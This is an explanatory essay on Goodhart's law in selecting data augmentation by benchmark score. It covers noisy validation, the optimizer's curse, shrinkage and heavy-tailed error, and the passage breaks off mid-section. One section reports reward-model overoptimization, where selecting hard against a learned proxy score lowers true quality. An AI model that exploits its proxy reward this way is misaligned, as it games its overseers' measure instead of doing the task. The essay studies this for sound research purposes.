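# Goodhart's law in the choice of data augmentation by benchmark score

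## What is being chosen when data augmentation is picked by its score?

Data augmentation is the practice of adding altered or synthetic examples to the data a machine-learning model learns from, in order to improve the model. In *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification*, Yang, Sinnott and colleagues (2022) trace its use in image recognition to LeNet-5, a 1990s network whose makers distorted pictures of characters, and then to AlexNet, whose makers in 2012 reduced the error rate by about 1% by cropping, mirroring and recolouring photographs. Researchers now have far more ways of producing extra examples than they can reason through one by one, so they usually choose by comparing scores. Under Goodhart's law, a number becomes a worse guide once people use it to make decisions, and choosing an augmentation by its score is a small, fairly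 clean case of using a number this way.

### Where the extra examples come from

The simplest case is rotating a photograph. A picture of a dog turned by ten degrees is still a picture of a dog, so a program can turn every picture in the training set a little and keep the labels. Yang and colleagues give 1 to 30 degrees as a helpful range for most image classification. But in photographs of house numbers, a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9, and the model then trains on a wrong label.

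Generative models can augment data by creating new images. In *Beyond Cropping and Rotation*, Goldfeder, Kaliyur and colleagues (2026) extract a photograph's outlines, depth or coarse colours, then have a diffusion model (an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step) produce a new image that keeps to them. If the image keeps only the outlines, the colours can change. That doesn't alter which model a car is, but it can remove most of what distinguishes one kind of flower from another.

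For text, the generator can be a language model. It takes a customer's complaint, "the battery died after two days", and returns "two days in, it stopped holding a charge", which keeps the original's label. Rewriting is also used at very large scale. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) reports that rewritten web pages made up 15% of the pretraining data of Phi-4, a Microsoft language model.

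"Generator" here means any of these sources, whether a set of image transformations or a generative model. An augmentation policy is a rule for which transformations to apply, how often and how strongly. A candidate is any one generator, policy or setting being compared.

People compare augmentation methods because none works well everywhere. Swapping in synonyms and inserting, deleting or reordering words at random helped small text classifiers, but another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that the same edits make large language models worse on most tasks.

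### Training, validation and test sets

A fair comparison needs real data that the model has not seen, so the researcher divides the real data into three sets. The model learns only from the training set. The researcher uses the validation set to choose among candidates, and the test set only to estimate how well the final model performs. Generated examples go into the training set only.

CIFAR-10, a widely used benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no separate validation set, so researchers who need one have to take it from the training images. When data are too scarce for that, researchers use K-fold cross-validation. They split the data into K parts, train K times, leaving out a different part each time, and average the scores on the parts left out.

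In practice, researchers apply these definitions loosely. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, describe tuning directly on the test set as common. Most papers on ImageNet, the large photograph benchmark, used the validation set for both developing and testing models, and Recht and colleagues use "validation" and "test" interchangeably when discussing it.

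### The selection loop

A person or a program proposes a candidate augmentation. The researcher trains a model on the real training examples plus the ones the candidate produces, then scores the model on the validation set. This repeats until the budget runs out, and the researcher then trains the final model with the highest-scoring candidate. Yang and colleagues describe the automated version as three components: a search space (the candidates on offer), a search algorithm (how to pick the next one to try) and an evaluation function (how to score it). They add that most searches stop after a preset number of rounds, since nobody can say in advance what score the best policy would reach.

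Goldfeder and colleagues provide a good example. Their candidates are small branching trees in which each node is one operation: one of four diffusion edits, a 3D rotation of the object, a bundle of ordinary crops, flips and colour shifts, or no change. The search starts with 14 trees, creates 8 more in each of 10 generations by mutation and splicing, and keeps the best 14 each time, so it scores up to 94 trees. To score a tree when each class has two or five photographs, they use K-fold cross-validation and train for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then train for 200 epochs with the winning tree and measure the result on the test set.

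Shrestha, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Brute Force to Semantic Insight*, searched more widely, with much less training per candidate. They used a program to generate 6,000 image transformations and measured the accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10 for one epoch with each. They then trained a language model on pairs in which one transformation had scored higher than the other, and had it propose ten new transformations per round for 28 rounds. They added any proposal that scored above 55% to the language model's training data. The average accuracy of its proposals rose from 43% to 56%, but the best proposal in each round showed no clear rise. In a loop like this, the score determines which transformations are tried next as well as which one wins, so a fault in the score also affects the choice of candidates.

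### Four gaps between the score and the goal

The researcher's target is usually performance on new real data after full training. The search loop compares augmentations by a proxy, a score that stands in for the target. The two can differ for at least four reasons, and several apply in most real searches.

A validation set is a finite sample. In one of the settings that Goldfeder and colleagues used, a model has to learn five classes from two photographs of each, ten photographs in all, and one more right answer raises accuracy by ten points. They therefore ranked trees there by validation loss, a finer-grained measure of error, instead of accuracy. Large sets help a lot. With 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at no more than one point either way. But rival augmentations can differ by less than that. On one food-photograph task, the tree from the Goldfeder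 search finished at 64.18% and a ready-made policy at 64.14%. Two models tested on the same images partly share the same sampling error, so the comparison is a bit more reliable than the interval suggests.

The result also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random elements of a training run, even when everything else stays the same. In the worst case that Goldfeder and colleagues report, repeated runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 10.4 points.

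Another gap between the score and the final result arises because fully training a model for every candidate often takes too much compute. Researchers instead run a reduced trial, with less data, a smaller model or fewer epochs than the final run. AutoAugment, the best-known early search for augmentation policies, reduced both the data and the model. Shrestha and colleagues trained for only one epoch. Their best transformation reached 61% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark on which fully trained models had passed 98% years before. Scripts with one varying transformation averaged 53%, those with two 48% and those with three 44%. Heavier augmentation may be worse for this network, but it is at least as plausible that it slows learning in the first epoch, and results from one epoch are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

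Then there is the benchmark itself, which may differ from the data the model will meet in use. Recht and colleagues tested this under about the kindest conditions possible. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the same sources as the originals, with the same labelling instructions, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split the difference in error between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three terms, where $D$ and $D'$ are the populations behind the two sets:

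$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The term $L_S - L_D$ is the adaptivity gap, the effect of years of tuning on the same test images. $L_D - L_{D'}$ is the distribution gap, a systematic difference between the two populations of images. $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is sampling error in the new set, which is too small to explain the drops with sets of this size. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the distribution gap. If the models had been overfit to the old test set, the newest ones should have lost the most, but they lost the least. When they kept only the easiest images from their new pool, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old ImageNet levels. So even a careful reconstruction of the benchmark differed enough to lower accuracy by ten points, and there is no reason to expect images from a hospital or a factory floor to match it even that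 closely.

The last gap arises when the score measures something other than downstream performance, meaning how well a model trained with the added examples does its task on real data. With one photograph per class, nothing is left for validation, so Goldfeder and colleagues tried substitutes. One was a clustering score, which passes the images through a pretrained network and checks whether each class forms a tight group, well apart from the others. When they used only the standard measure of this, the silhouette coefficient, the search settled on a tree of "do nothing" operations, so every added image was an exact copy of an original. Exact copies form perfectly tight clusters, which give the coefficient its maximum value of 1. The researchers' main version of the score therefore penalizes small clusters.

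They also tried ranking trees by training loss, and by validation on altered copies of the single photographs. The search and the operations were the same for all three proxies. On pet breeds, with the same network, the tree chosen by the penalised clustering score reached 86.2%, the one chosen by training loss 78.3%, and the one chosen by altered copies 76.1%. Ordinary random cropping, flipping and recolouring, with no search, gave 79.7%, so only the clustering score led to a better result than not searching.

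### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for relying on interest rates instead of direct limits on bank lending, which ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money (cash plus bank deposits, including those that pay interest) grew far faster than the estimate predicted. Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the relationship broke down within a couple of years of being published. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed the breakdown largely to the new rules, which had led banks to compete for deposits and so changed what he had measured.

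He noticed something else as well. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He put this into a jocular footnote for a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone leans on it for control. Most people know the later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number people aim at, which in the vocabulary used above is the proxy.)

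Neither wording explains why the regularity would collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons. Throughout, $G$ is the goal and $M$ is the metric somebody uses to pursue it.

In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, the metric is the goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$, so selecting for a high $M$ selects for both a high $G$ and lucky noise. If ten augmentation policies are equally good, one will still come first because of the particular validation images or random seed, and its score will be too high. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable with any inexact metric. The metric is still useful, because in their model a high $M$ still goes with a higher $G$ than average.

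In the **extremal** form, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but selection pushes it out of that range. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. The augmentation search that ended in copies fits this form well. Goldfeder and colleagues compared a successful tree with a failed one on flower photographs and found tight, separate clusters in the success and overlapping ones in the failure, so tightness seemed a reasonable goal. But the tightest possible cluster is a set of identical images.

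In the **causal** form, someone acts on the metric, or on something linked to it, and the action breaks the metric's connection with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who drills general test-taking skills, after which scores on two tests agree less than they used to. For augmentation, suppose that models that do well on a benchmark of artificially blurred photographs have also tended to do well in fog and at dusk. If a researcher then adds the same artificial blur to the training set, the benchmark score goes up, but the change may not help in fog.

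In the **adversarial** form, a second party with different goals knows the metric and acts on that knowledge. A company that sells synthetic training data, and knows which benchmark its customers use to compare suppliers, can write examples that closely resemble the benchmark's questions. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) analyse a related problem, in which the training data are clean but the people a prediction model is later applied to alter their own inputs, at some loss to themselves.

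An honest researcher working alone can run into regressional, extremal and causal effects, and may do so by being thorough. The adversarial form needs a second party, and what counts as one is debatable. Manheim and Garrabrant include the case in which someone gives an agent the metric as its goal and the agent's own selection then makes the other effects worse. The language model that Shrestha and colleagues trained on accuracy scores could count as such an agent. It could equally count as a search algorithm, in which case the problem is regressional or extremal and there is no second party. The extra selection pressure is there either way, and it matters more than the label.

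The same gap can produce more than one form of Goodhart's law. A small validation set mostly produces regressional effects. A reduced trial can also produce them if short runs are merely noisy, but it can produce an extremal effect if the search moves towards augmentations so strong that their performance in short training no longer predicts their performance in long training.

### An inflated score and a wrong choice

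"The score was misleading" can mean two things with quite different consequences. Let $M_w$ and $G_w$ be the winner's validation score and true performance, and let $G_b$ be the true performance of the best available candidate. The winner's optimism, which some papers call meta-overfitting, is $M_w - G_w$, the amount by which its score overstates its true performance. The shortfall from choosing it is $G_b - G_w$, which is zero when the winner is the best candidate.

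Suppose policy A's true accuracy is 80% and policy B's is 82%. If they score 83% and 86%, the researcher correctly picks B, though its score is four points too high. If they score 84% and 82%, the researcher picks A, whose score is also four points too high, and loses two points of real accuracy. If they score 80% and 79%, the researcher again makes the wrong choice, even though A's score is exactly right. Knowing how much the winner's score overstates its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the choice was good. A fresh test set will correct the reported accuracy, but it can't recover a better policy that the researcher has already discarded.

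In the CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues, the top model's original score was too high, but the model was still the right choice. It was trained with an AutoAugment policy, and its accuracy fell from 98.4% on the original test set to 95.5% on the new images. It stayed in first place, and its lead over the model originally ranked sixth grew from 1.3 points to 2.5. Recht and colleagues attribute the fall to harder images, so it isn't optimism in the strict sense. On ImageNet, the original leader fell to third on the new images and the model originally ranked fourth moved up to first. Choosing the original leader was formally wrong, but it made almost no difference to accuracy because both models scored 72.2% on the new images.

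Worse mistakes do occur, although the evidence for any single one tends to be weak. On flower photographs with two examples per class, the tree that won the Goldfeder search reached 73.7% with their main network, against 78.6% for trees drawn at random from the same search space and 86.6% for the ready-made AutoAugment policy. The standard deviations for the searched and random trees were 3.7 and 2.1 points, over as few as three runs each, so the loss to random trees could be due to chance, but the larger gap to AutoAugment is harder to explain that way. In the same experiment on five other datasets, the searched tree beat the random ones.

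*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a range of regimes that depend on how extreme the proxy's error can be relative to the goal. In the mildest, raising the proxy keeps improving the goal, even if the winner's score overstates how good it is. In more severe regimes, raising the proxy further achieves nothing, and in the most severe it makes the goal worse.

Goldfeder and colleagues found a wrong choice of their own by checking their search against common sense. They reasoned that flowers need to keep their colours, so they built a tree by hand for the task with one photograph per class. It beat every tree that the search had found with the original clustering score. They then doubled the penalty for small clusters, and the search returned a tree that beat the handmade one, with accuracy up from 64.4% to 67.5%, a difference of about one standard deviation. They had compared four versions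 of the clustering score by final accuracy on a single subset of the flower data, so the proxy was itself chosen by score. They leave to future work whether the better version also works better on other datasets.

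## Why does the highest score mislead, and can more searching make the choice worse?

Luck with the validation images and the random seed averages out across many candidates, but a researcher who keeps only the top scorer tends to pick one that got lucky. Its score therefore tends to be too high, by an amount that depends on how much the candidates truly differ and how noisy their scores are.

### Scores as true performance plus noise

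Suppose a researcher compares $K$ generators. Generator $i$ has true performance $G_i$ and gets the score

$$M_i = G_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. In the simplest model, true performance varies between generators along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The noise is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $e$, and it is independent of true performance and of the noise in the other scores. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$.

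Let $\kappa_K$ be the average value of the highest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. The winner's expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[M_w] = \mu + \kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

How much of that is real? The covariance between a generator's score and its true performance is $s^2$, because the noise adds nothing to it, and the variance of the score is $s^2+e^2$. For normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is the ratio of these two numbers:

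$$\mathbb{E}[G_i \mid M_i = m] = \mu + h\,(m-\mu), \qquad h = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the mean. If true differences and noise have equal variance, $h$ is one half, and a generator that scores two points above average is probably about one point better. The noise in each score is independent, so knowing that the other generators scored lower doesn't change the prediction for the winner. Its expected true performance and its optimism are therefore

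$$\mathbb{E}[G_w] = \mu + h\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M_w-G_w] = (1-h)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

Suppose 50 generators have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a researcher scores each on 1,000 images. At about 90% accuracy, the noise from the choice of images is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/1000}$, or about 0.95 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.07 points, and $h$ is 0.22. The winner scores about 2.4 points above the average generator, but only about 0.5 points of that is real improvement and the other 1.9 are optimism. The generator with the highest true accuracy would be about 1.1 points above average, so the researcher gets a bit under half of the available improvement. That share is $\sqrt{h}$ for any number of candidates. With 10,000 images, the noise would fall to 0.3 points, the winner's true advantage would rise to 0.96 points,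 and the optimism would fall to 0.35.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a model of this kind on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the language model wrote four versions of an instruction, and Hu and Tang scored all of them on 600 questions. They then repeatedly picked the winner using 8 to 256 of the questions and measured its lead over the average version on the rest, to see how much of its apparent lead was real. Across nine settings, the formula's predictions of the real share were off by 0.064 on average, on a scale where 1 means the whole lead was real. When they chose with 16 questions, only between 1 and 51% of the apparent lead was real. They estimated the formula's inputs from the same data, so the result tests the formula's shape more than its ability to forecast.

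### The optimizer's curse

The general result doesn't need normal distributions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. They were writing about business decisions, and they named the effect the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $w$ be the option with the highest score and $b$ the truly best one. Then

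$$M_w - G_w \;\ge\; M_w - G_b \;\ge\; M_b - G_b$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the right one holds because no option scored higher than $w$. If the score of $b$ is right on average, the last term averages zero, so the winner's score is on average at least as high as its true performance.

The winner's curse is largest when the options are equally good. With independent normal noise, the winner's score is then too high by an average of 0.85 noise standard deviations for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. If ten augmentation policies all have a true accuracy of 90% and are scored on 1,000 images, the winner will appear about 1.5 percentage points better on average, even though it is no better than the rest.

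Real differences between the options reduce the inflation, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one noise standard deviation, the winner's score is inflated by 0.54 standard deviations, and the winner is the right choice 73% of the time. When the spacing is two, the inflation falls to 0.21 and the winner is right 92% of the time. The original paper reported inflation of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

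The old figures agree with a different quantity, the gap between the winner's score and the true value of the *best* option. The two gaps are easy to confuse, and they differ by exactly the shortfall from choosing wrongly:

$$M_w - G_w = (M_w - G_b) + (G_b - G_w)$$

At a spacing of one standard deviation, this is 0.54 = 0.22 + 0.32. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, lists three definitions of the winner's curse that researchers have used, so it's worth checking which comparison a published figure makes.

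Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. Shrinkage is the simplest version of this. When all scores are equally noisy, every score shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking does not change.

Shrinkage also needs a value for $h$, which is hard to estimate from a single search. The number of images determines $e$, and subtracting $e^2$ from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of $s^2$. In the example with 50 generators, that is 1.15 − 0.90 = 0.25. But a variance calculated from 50 scores has a standard error of about 20%, or 0.23 here, which is nearly as large as the estimate of $s^2$. Lowering or raising the variance by one standard error gives $h$ = 0.02 or $h$ = 0.35, so a lead of 2.4 points could shrink to almost nothing or to 0.8. Hu and Tang had the same difficulty with 16 questions. With shrinkage,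 the winners' average lead was within 0.6 points of the real one, compared with an error of 5.0 points without it, but the estimate of $h$ from any single run was imprecise.

### Scoring every candidate on the same images

So far we have assumed that the noise in each score is independent. In practice, researchers usually score every candidate on the same validation images, which reduces the overestimate in the winner's score. Ben-Haim reproduces a small example from Smith and Winkler that shows why. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and so is the winner's score. If the errors always agree, the winner's score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average.

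Validation images produce this kind of agreement because some of them are hard for any network, so a set that happens to contain many hard images lowers every score. The noise then has two parts, $\varepsilon_i = c + \eta_i$, where $c$ is the same for every candidate and $\eta_i$ is specific to candidate $i$. The ranking depends only on differences between scores, so $c$ cancels out. It still shifts the winner's reported score, but it averages zero over fresh validation sets. The formulas for the winner's true performance and optimism therefore still hold on average, with the variance of $\eta_i$ in place of $e^2$. If half the noise variance in the example is shared, the winner of the 50 generators is truly 0.67 points better than average instead of 0.52, and its optimism falls from 1.9 points to 1.2.

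Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the difference for language models and simple classifiers. One comparison tested eight ways of running the same language model, with a budget of 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. When all eight settings answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the best setting's true accuracy by 3.1 points, and the chosen setting was 0.4 points worse than the best. When each answered its own eight questions, the figures were 18.9 and 2.5 points. Across all comparisons, sharing questions reduced the overstatement by a median factor of 4.9. Cancellation explains only part of this reduction, because sharing also gave each of the eight settings eight times as many questions, which by itself cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

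Viakhirev and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the average optimism that holds for any noise distribution. For $K$ independent scores with total noise variance $V$, the limit is $\sqrt{(K-1)/(2K)}\,\sqrt{V}$. For 50 scores with noise of 0.95 points each, this is about 4.7 points. If the 50 generators are all equally good and the noise is normal, the optimism is 2.1 points, so a less favourable noise distribution could at most roughly double it.

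### When a lucky seed counts as noise

The seed is a second source of luck, but whether it counts as noise depends on which network the researcher ends up using. If they deploy the network they scored, a good seed is a real advantage because it made that network better. In the usual selection loop, they instead use the winning generator to train a new network, which gets a new seed and loses that advantage.

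The difference can be large. Suppose that in the example with 50 generators, the seed adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The winning network then scores about 2.8 points above average, but it is truly only about 1.1 points better than average. A new network trained with the same generator would be expected to beat the average by less than 0.5 points.

One pool that Viakhirev and colleagues studied contains 16 classifiers that differ only in their seed. Because they never retrain the classifiers, they count the differences between seeds as differences in true performance. This is right for choosing a finished network, but a researcher who is choosing a generator and will retrain has to count the same differences as noise.

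### More candidates help if they come from the same population

A larger search inflates the winner's score, but under the model above, that is not a reason to search less. The table shows expected values for the example with 1,000 validation images and independent noise, in points above the average generator.

| Generators compared | Winner's score | Winner's true accuracy | Optimism | Accuracy of the truly best generator |
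|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 2.41 | 0.52 | 1.89 | 1.12 |
| 500 | 3.26 | 0.71 | 2.55 | 1.52 |

The winner's true accuracy rises with every row because $\kappa_K$ rises and $h$ stays the same. But going from 50 generators to 500 takes ten times as many training runs and adds only 0.18 points of true accuracy, while optimism grows by 0.66 points.

The essay *Constructing Goodhart* makes the same point about Goodhart's law in general. It quotes a comment by John Maxwell that, when a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". A very high score tends to occur where both the goal and the noise are high. More searching can make the choice worse only if one of these assumptions about the proxy fails.

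### Candidates that are worse and noisier

The simplest change is to let some generators be noisier than others. Suppose one generator is stable, with a true accuracy of 90% and noise of 0.5 points, and its rivals are unstable, with a true accuracy of 89% and noise of 2 points. With one unstable rival, the difference between the two scores averages one point in favour of the stable generator, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2+2^2}$, or 2.06. The unstable generator therefore comes first with probability

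$$1-\Phi(1/2.06) \approx 0.31$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With five unstable rivals, the chance that one of them wins is 82%, and with 20 it is over 99%. As the number of rivals grows from 1 to 20, the winner's expected score rises from 90.4% to 92.7%, while its expected true accuracy falls from 89.7% to 89.0%. The researcher sees steady progress and ends up with a worse generator.

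More searching makes the choice worse both because the added generators have noisier scores and because they are worse on average. If they were worse but had the same half-point noise as the stable generator, the chance of choosing one would rise from 8% with one added generator to about 45% with 20. With the extra noise, choosing one of the 20 is nearly certain.

Candidates with similar accuracies have similar noise from the choice of images, so any large differences in noise must come mostly from training. Such differences seem to occur, since results in the flower experiment by Goldfeder and colleagues varied more with the searched tree than with random trees, although there were few runs.

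Here shrinkage can change the ranking, because noisier scores shrink more. Suppose the researcher expects generators of this kind to be about 89% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A stable generator's score of 90% then shrinks halfway toward 89%, to 89.5%. An unstable generator's score of 92.7% shrinks 94% of the way, to 89.2%, so the stable generator ranks first. But this works only if the researcher knows how noisy each candidate's score is, and they can't learn that from one run per candidate.

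A similar reversal can occur when a search starts from a good default and most changes to it are harmful. Hu and Tang analysed a loop that replaces its current instruction whenever a rewrite scores higher. If every rewrite is slightly and equally harmful, writing more of them in each round makes it more likely that one will win by luck. Performance then drifts down, even though each accepted rewrite scored higher than the instruction it replaced. This result assumes new validation questions in every round. When the loop reuses the same questions, the current instruction's own lucky score makes it harder to replace, which may limit the damage. In eight runs that reused the same 16 questions to choose instructions for sorting bank customers' queries, scores on those questions rose by 12.5 points. True accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, with a standard error of 0.7, so the search brought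 no improvement but did no clear harm.

Even without noise in the score, maximizing it can also make a good default worse. Commenters on *Constructing Goodhart* worked out a simple geometric example. The goal is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the options are the points of a disc, $x^2+y^2 \le 2$. Inside the disc, increasing $x$ with $y$ held fixed improves the goal, so $x$ looks like a good proxy. The best point is $x=y=1$, where the goal is 2. Someone who starts there and maximizes $x$ moves along the edge to $x=\sqrt{2}$, $y=0$, where the goal is only about 1.41. An augmentation policy already tuned for general use may be in a similar position, where any further gain on one benchmark worsens something the benchmark doesn't measure.

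### Errors with heavy tails

The effect of strong selection depends on how rare very large errors are. They are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but not under some others. A good candidate with $G=1$ needs an error of $m-1$ to reach a score of $m$, while a bad one with $G=0$ needs an error of $m$. If $p$ is the probability density of the error, the ratio $p(m-1)/p(m)$ measures how strongly a score of $m$ favours the good candidate.

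| Distribution of the error | Ratio $p(m-1)/p(m)$ | Effect of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation $e$ | $\exp\!\big((2m-1)/2e^2\big)$ | Stronger and stronger evidence for the good candidate |
| Exponential, rate $\lambda$ | $e^{\lambda}$ | No change in the evidence |
| Power law, exponent $\beta$ | $\big(m/(m-1)\big)^{\beta}$ | Weaker and weaker evidence, until there is none |

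If the error follows a power law with exponent 3.5, a score of 2 favours the good candidate by 11 to 1, a score of 5 by 2.2 to 1, and a score of 20 by only 1.2 to 1. A score of 20 is so far above what the goal could explain that it must be almost all error, and the bad candidate is nearly as likely to have an error that large.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results that follow this pattern. When goal and error are both normally distributed, stricter selection keeps raising the goal, although the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates slowly approaches zero. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the goal rises and then levels off, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the error instead follows a power law, the goal rises, peaks and then falls back to the average of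 unselected candidates. They call this a strong Goodhart's law because score and goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether its tail is thicker or thinner than the error's.

They draw a rough rule from the power-law case: even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates could be counterproductive. An augmentation search could not stay within that limit, since picking the best of 50 candidates means selecting the top 2%. There is no such limit when the error is normal, so the rule depends on what is assumed about the tails of the error distribution.

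In these cases, heavy-tailed error can undo the benefit of selection, but it leaves the researcher no worse off than choosing at random. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the thickest error tails, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. They also simulate a recommendation program whose developers underestimate how addictive its content is. Over 100,000 settings, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score reached 986 on the goal, while the best setting reached 56,539.

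Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically, and sorted the outcomes by what happens to the goal under ever stricter selection:

- With no Goodhart effect, the goal goes to its maximum and the proxy stays informative.
- In the benign form, the goal still goes to its maximum, although the correlation with the proxy fades to zero.
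- In the weak form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the strong form, the goal goes to its minimum.

These definitions differ slightly from the earlier ones. A goal falling back to its unselected average counts as the strong form of Goodhart's law in the 2024 paper, but only as the weak form in the 2025 paper.

For normal goal and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign form even when the two are correlated, provided that the goal varies more than the error. If $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ that of the error and $c$ their covariance, the expected goal of candidates that score above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

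$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $c=0$ the fraction is the shrinkage factor $h$. The proviso matters for augmentation because, in the example with 50 generators, the noise varies more than the true accuracies do, so the covariance $c$ can be negative enough to make $a+c$ negative. Higher scores would then go with worse generators, even though all the distributions are normal. Choosing images at random wouldn't cause this, but a scoring method that systematically inflated the scores of weaker generators could.

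Their example of the strong form combines an exponential goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. As selection gets stricter, the goal falls toward zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because in this construction a lighter tail makes large errors coincide more closely with low goal values. A heavier tail is therefore not always more dangerous, and the relationship between error and goal can matter more.

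Accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, so the error in an augmentation score can't follow a power law very far, and the noise from counting right answers on 1,000 images is close to normal. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to make a larger search choose worse, and a faulty generator is a more likely cause. If one generator out of hundreds puts near-copies of the validation images into the training set, its score may rise by many points while the other scores don't change, and a larger search is more likely to include such a generator and pick it.

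### Best-of-n selection against a learned score

The best-known measurements of a reversal come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a GPT-3 series model to write $n$ answers to a prompt, and kept the answer with the highest score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, both to label the training data for the smaller proxy models that chose the answers and to provide the true score. As $n$ grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell.

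They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of the original ones. For best-of-$n$ selection it has a simple formula, and they used its square root:

$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The gold score, relative to its starting value, then followed the curve

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

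where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy model. The term $\alpha d$ is the gain from selection and $\beta d^2$ the loss from selecting too hard. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$, the decline can take a long time. If the peak came at 10 answers, for instance, it would take about 740 to cancel the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, where $d$ is 2.4, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000 answers, where $d$ is 3.2. Proxy models with more parameters or more training data generally led to higher gold scores.

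They also used the shrinkage formula to narrow down the cause. If the gold score were normally distributed and the proxy score were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. It fell instead, so either the noise had a different distribution or the cause was a form of Goodhart's law other than the regressional one, but the experiments don't show which.

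This 2022 work used models that are small by current standards, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ varied with the size of the reward model, so their values can't be assumed to hold in another setting. It also isn't about augmentation. A learned reward model can have systematic errors that a strong search finds, whereas accuracy on real validation images has fewer of them. The closest parallel in augmentation is a search that ranks generated examples with a learned quality score and keeps the top ones.

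### A larger pool with one bad program

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, reports a reversal that involves only selection from a fixed pool. The experiment was in algorithm design, not augmentation. A language model wrote programs to find DNA motifs, the short patterns that proteins attach to. The score used to choose among the programs came from a quick test on 15 artificial cases. A fuller benchmark used DNA data for 53 proteins and measured how well a program's motifs separate stretches of DNA that a protein binds from those it doesn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

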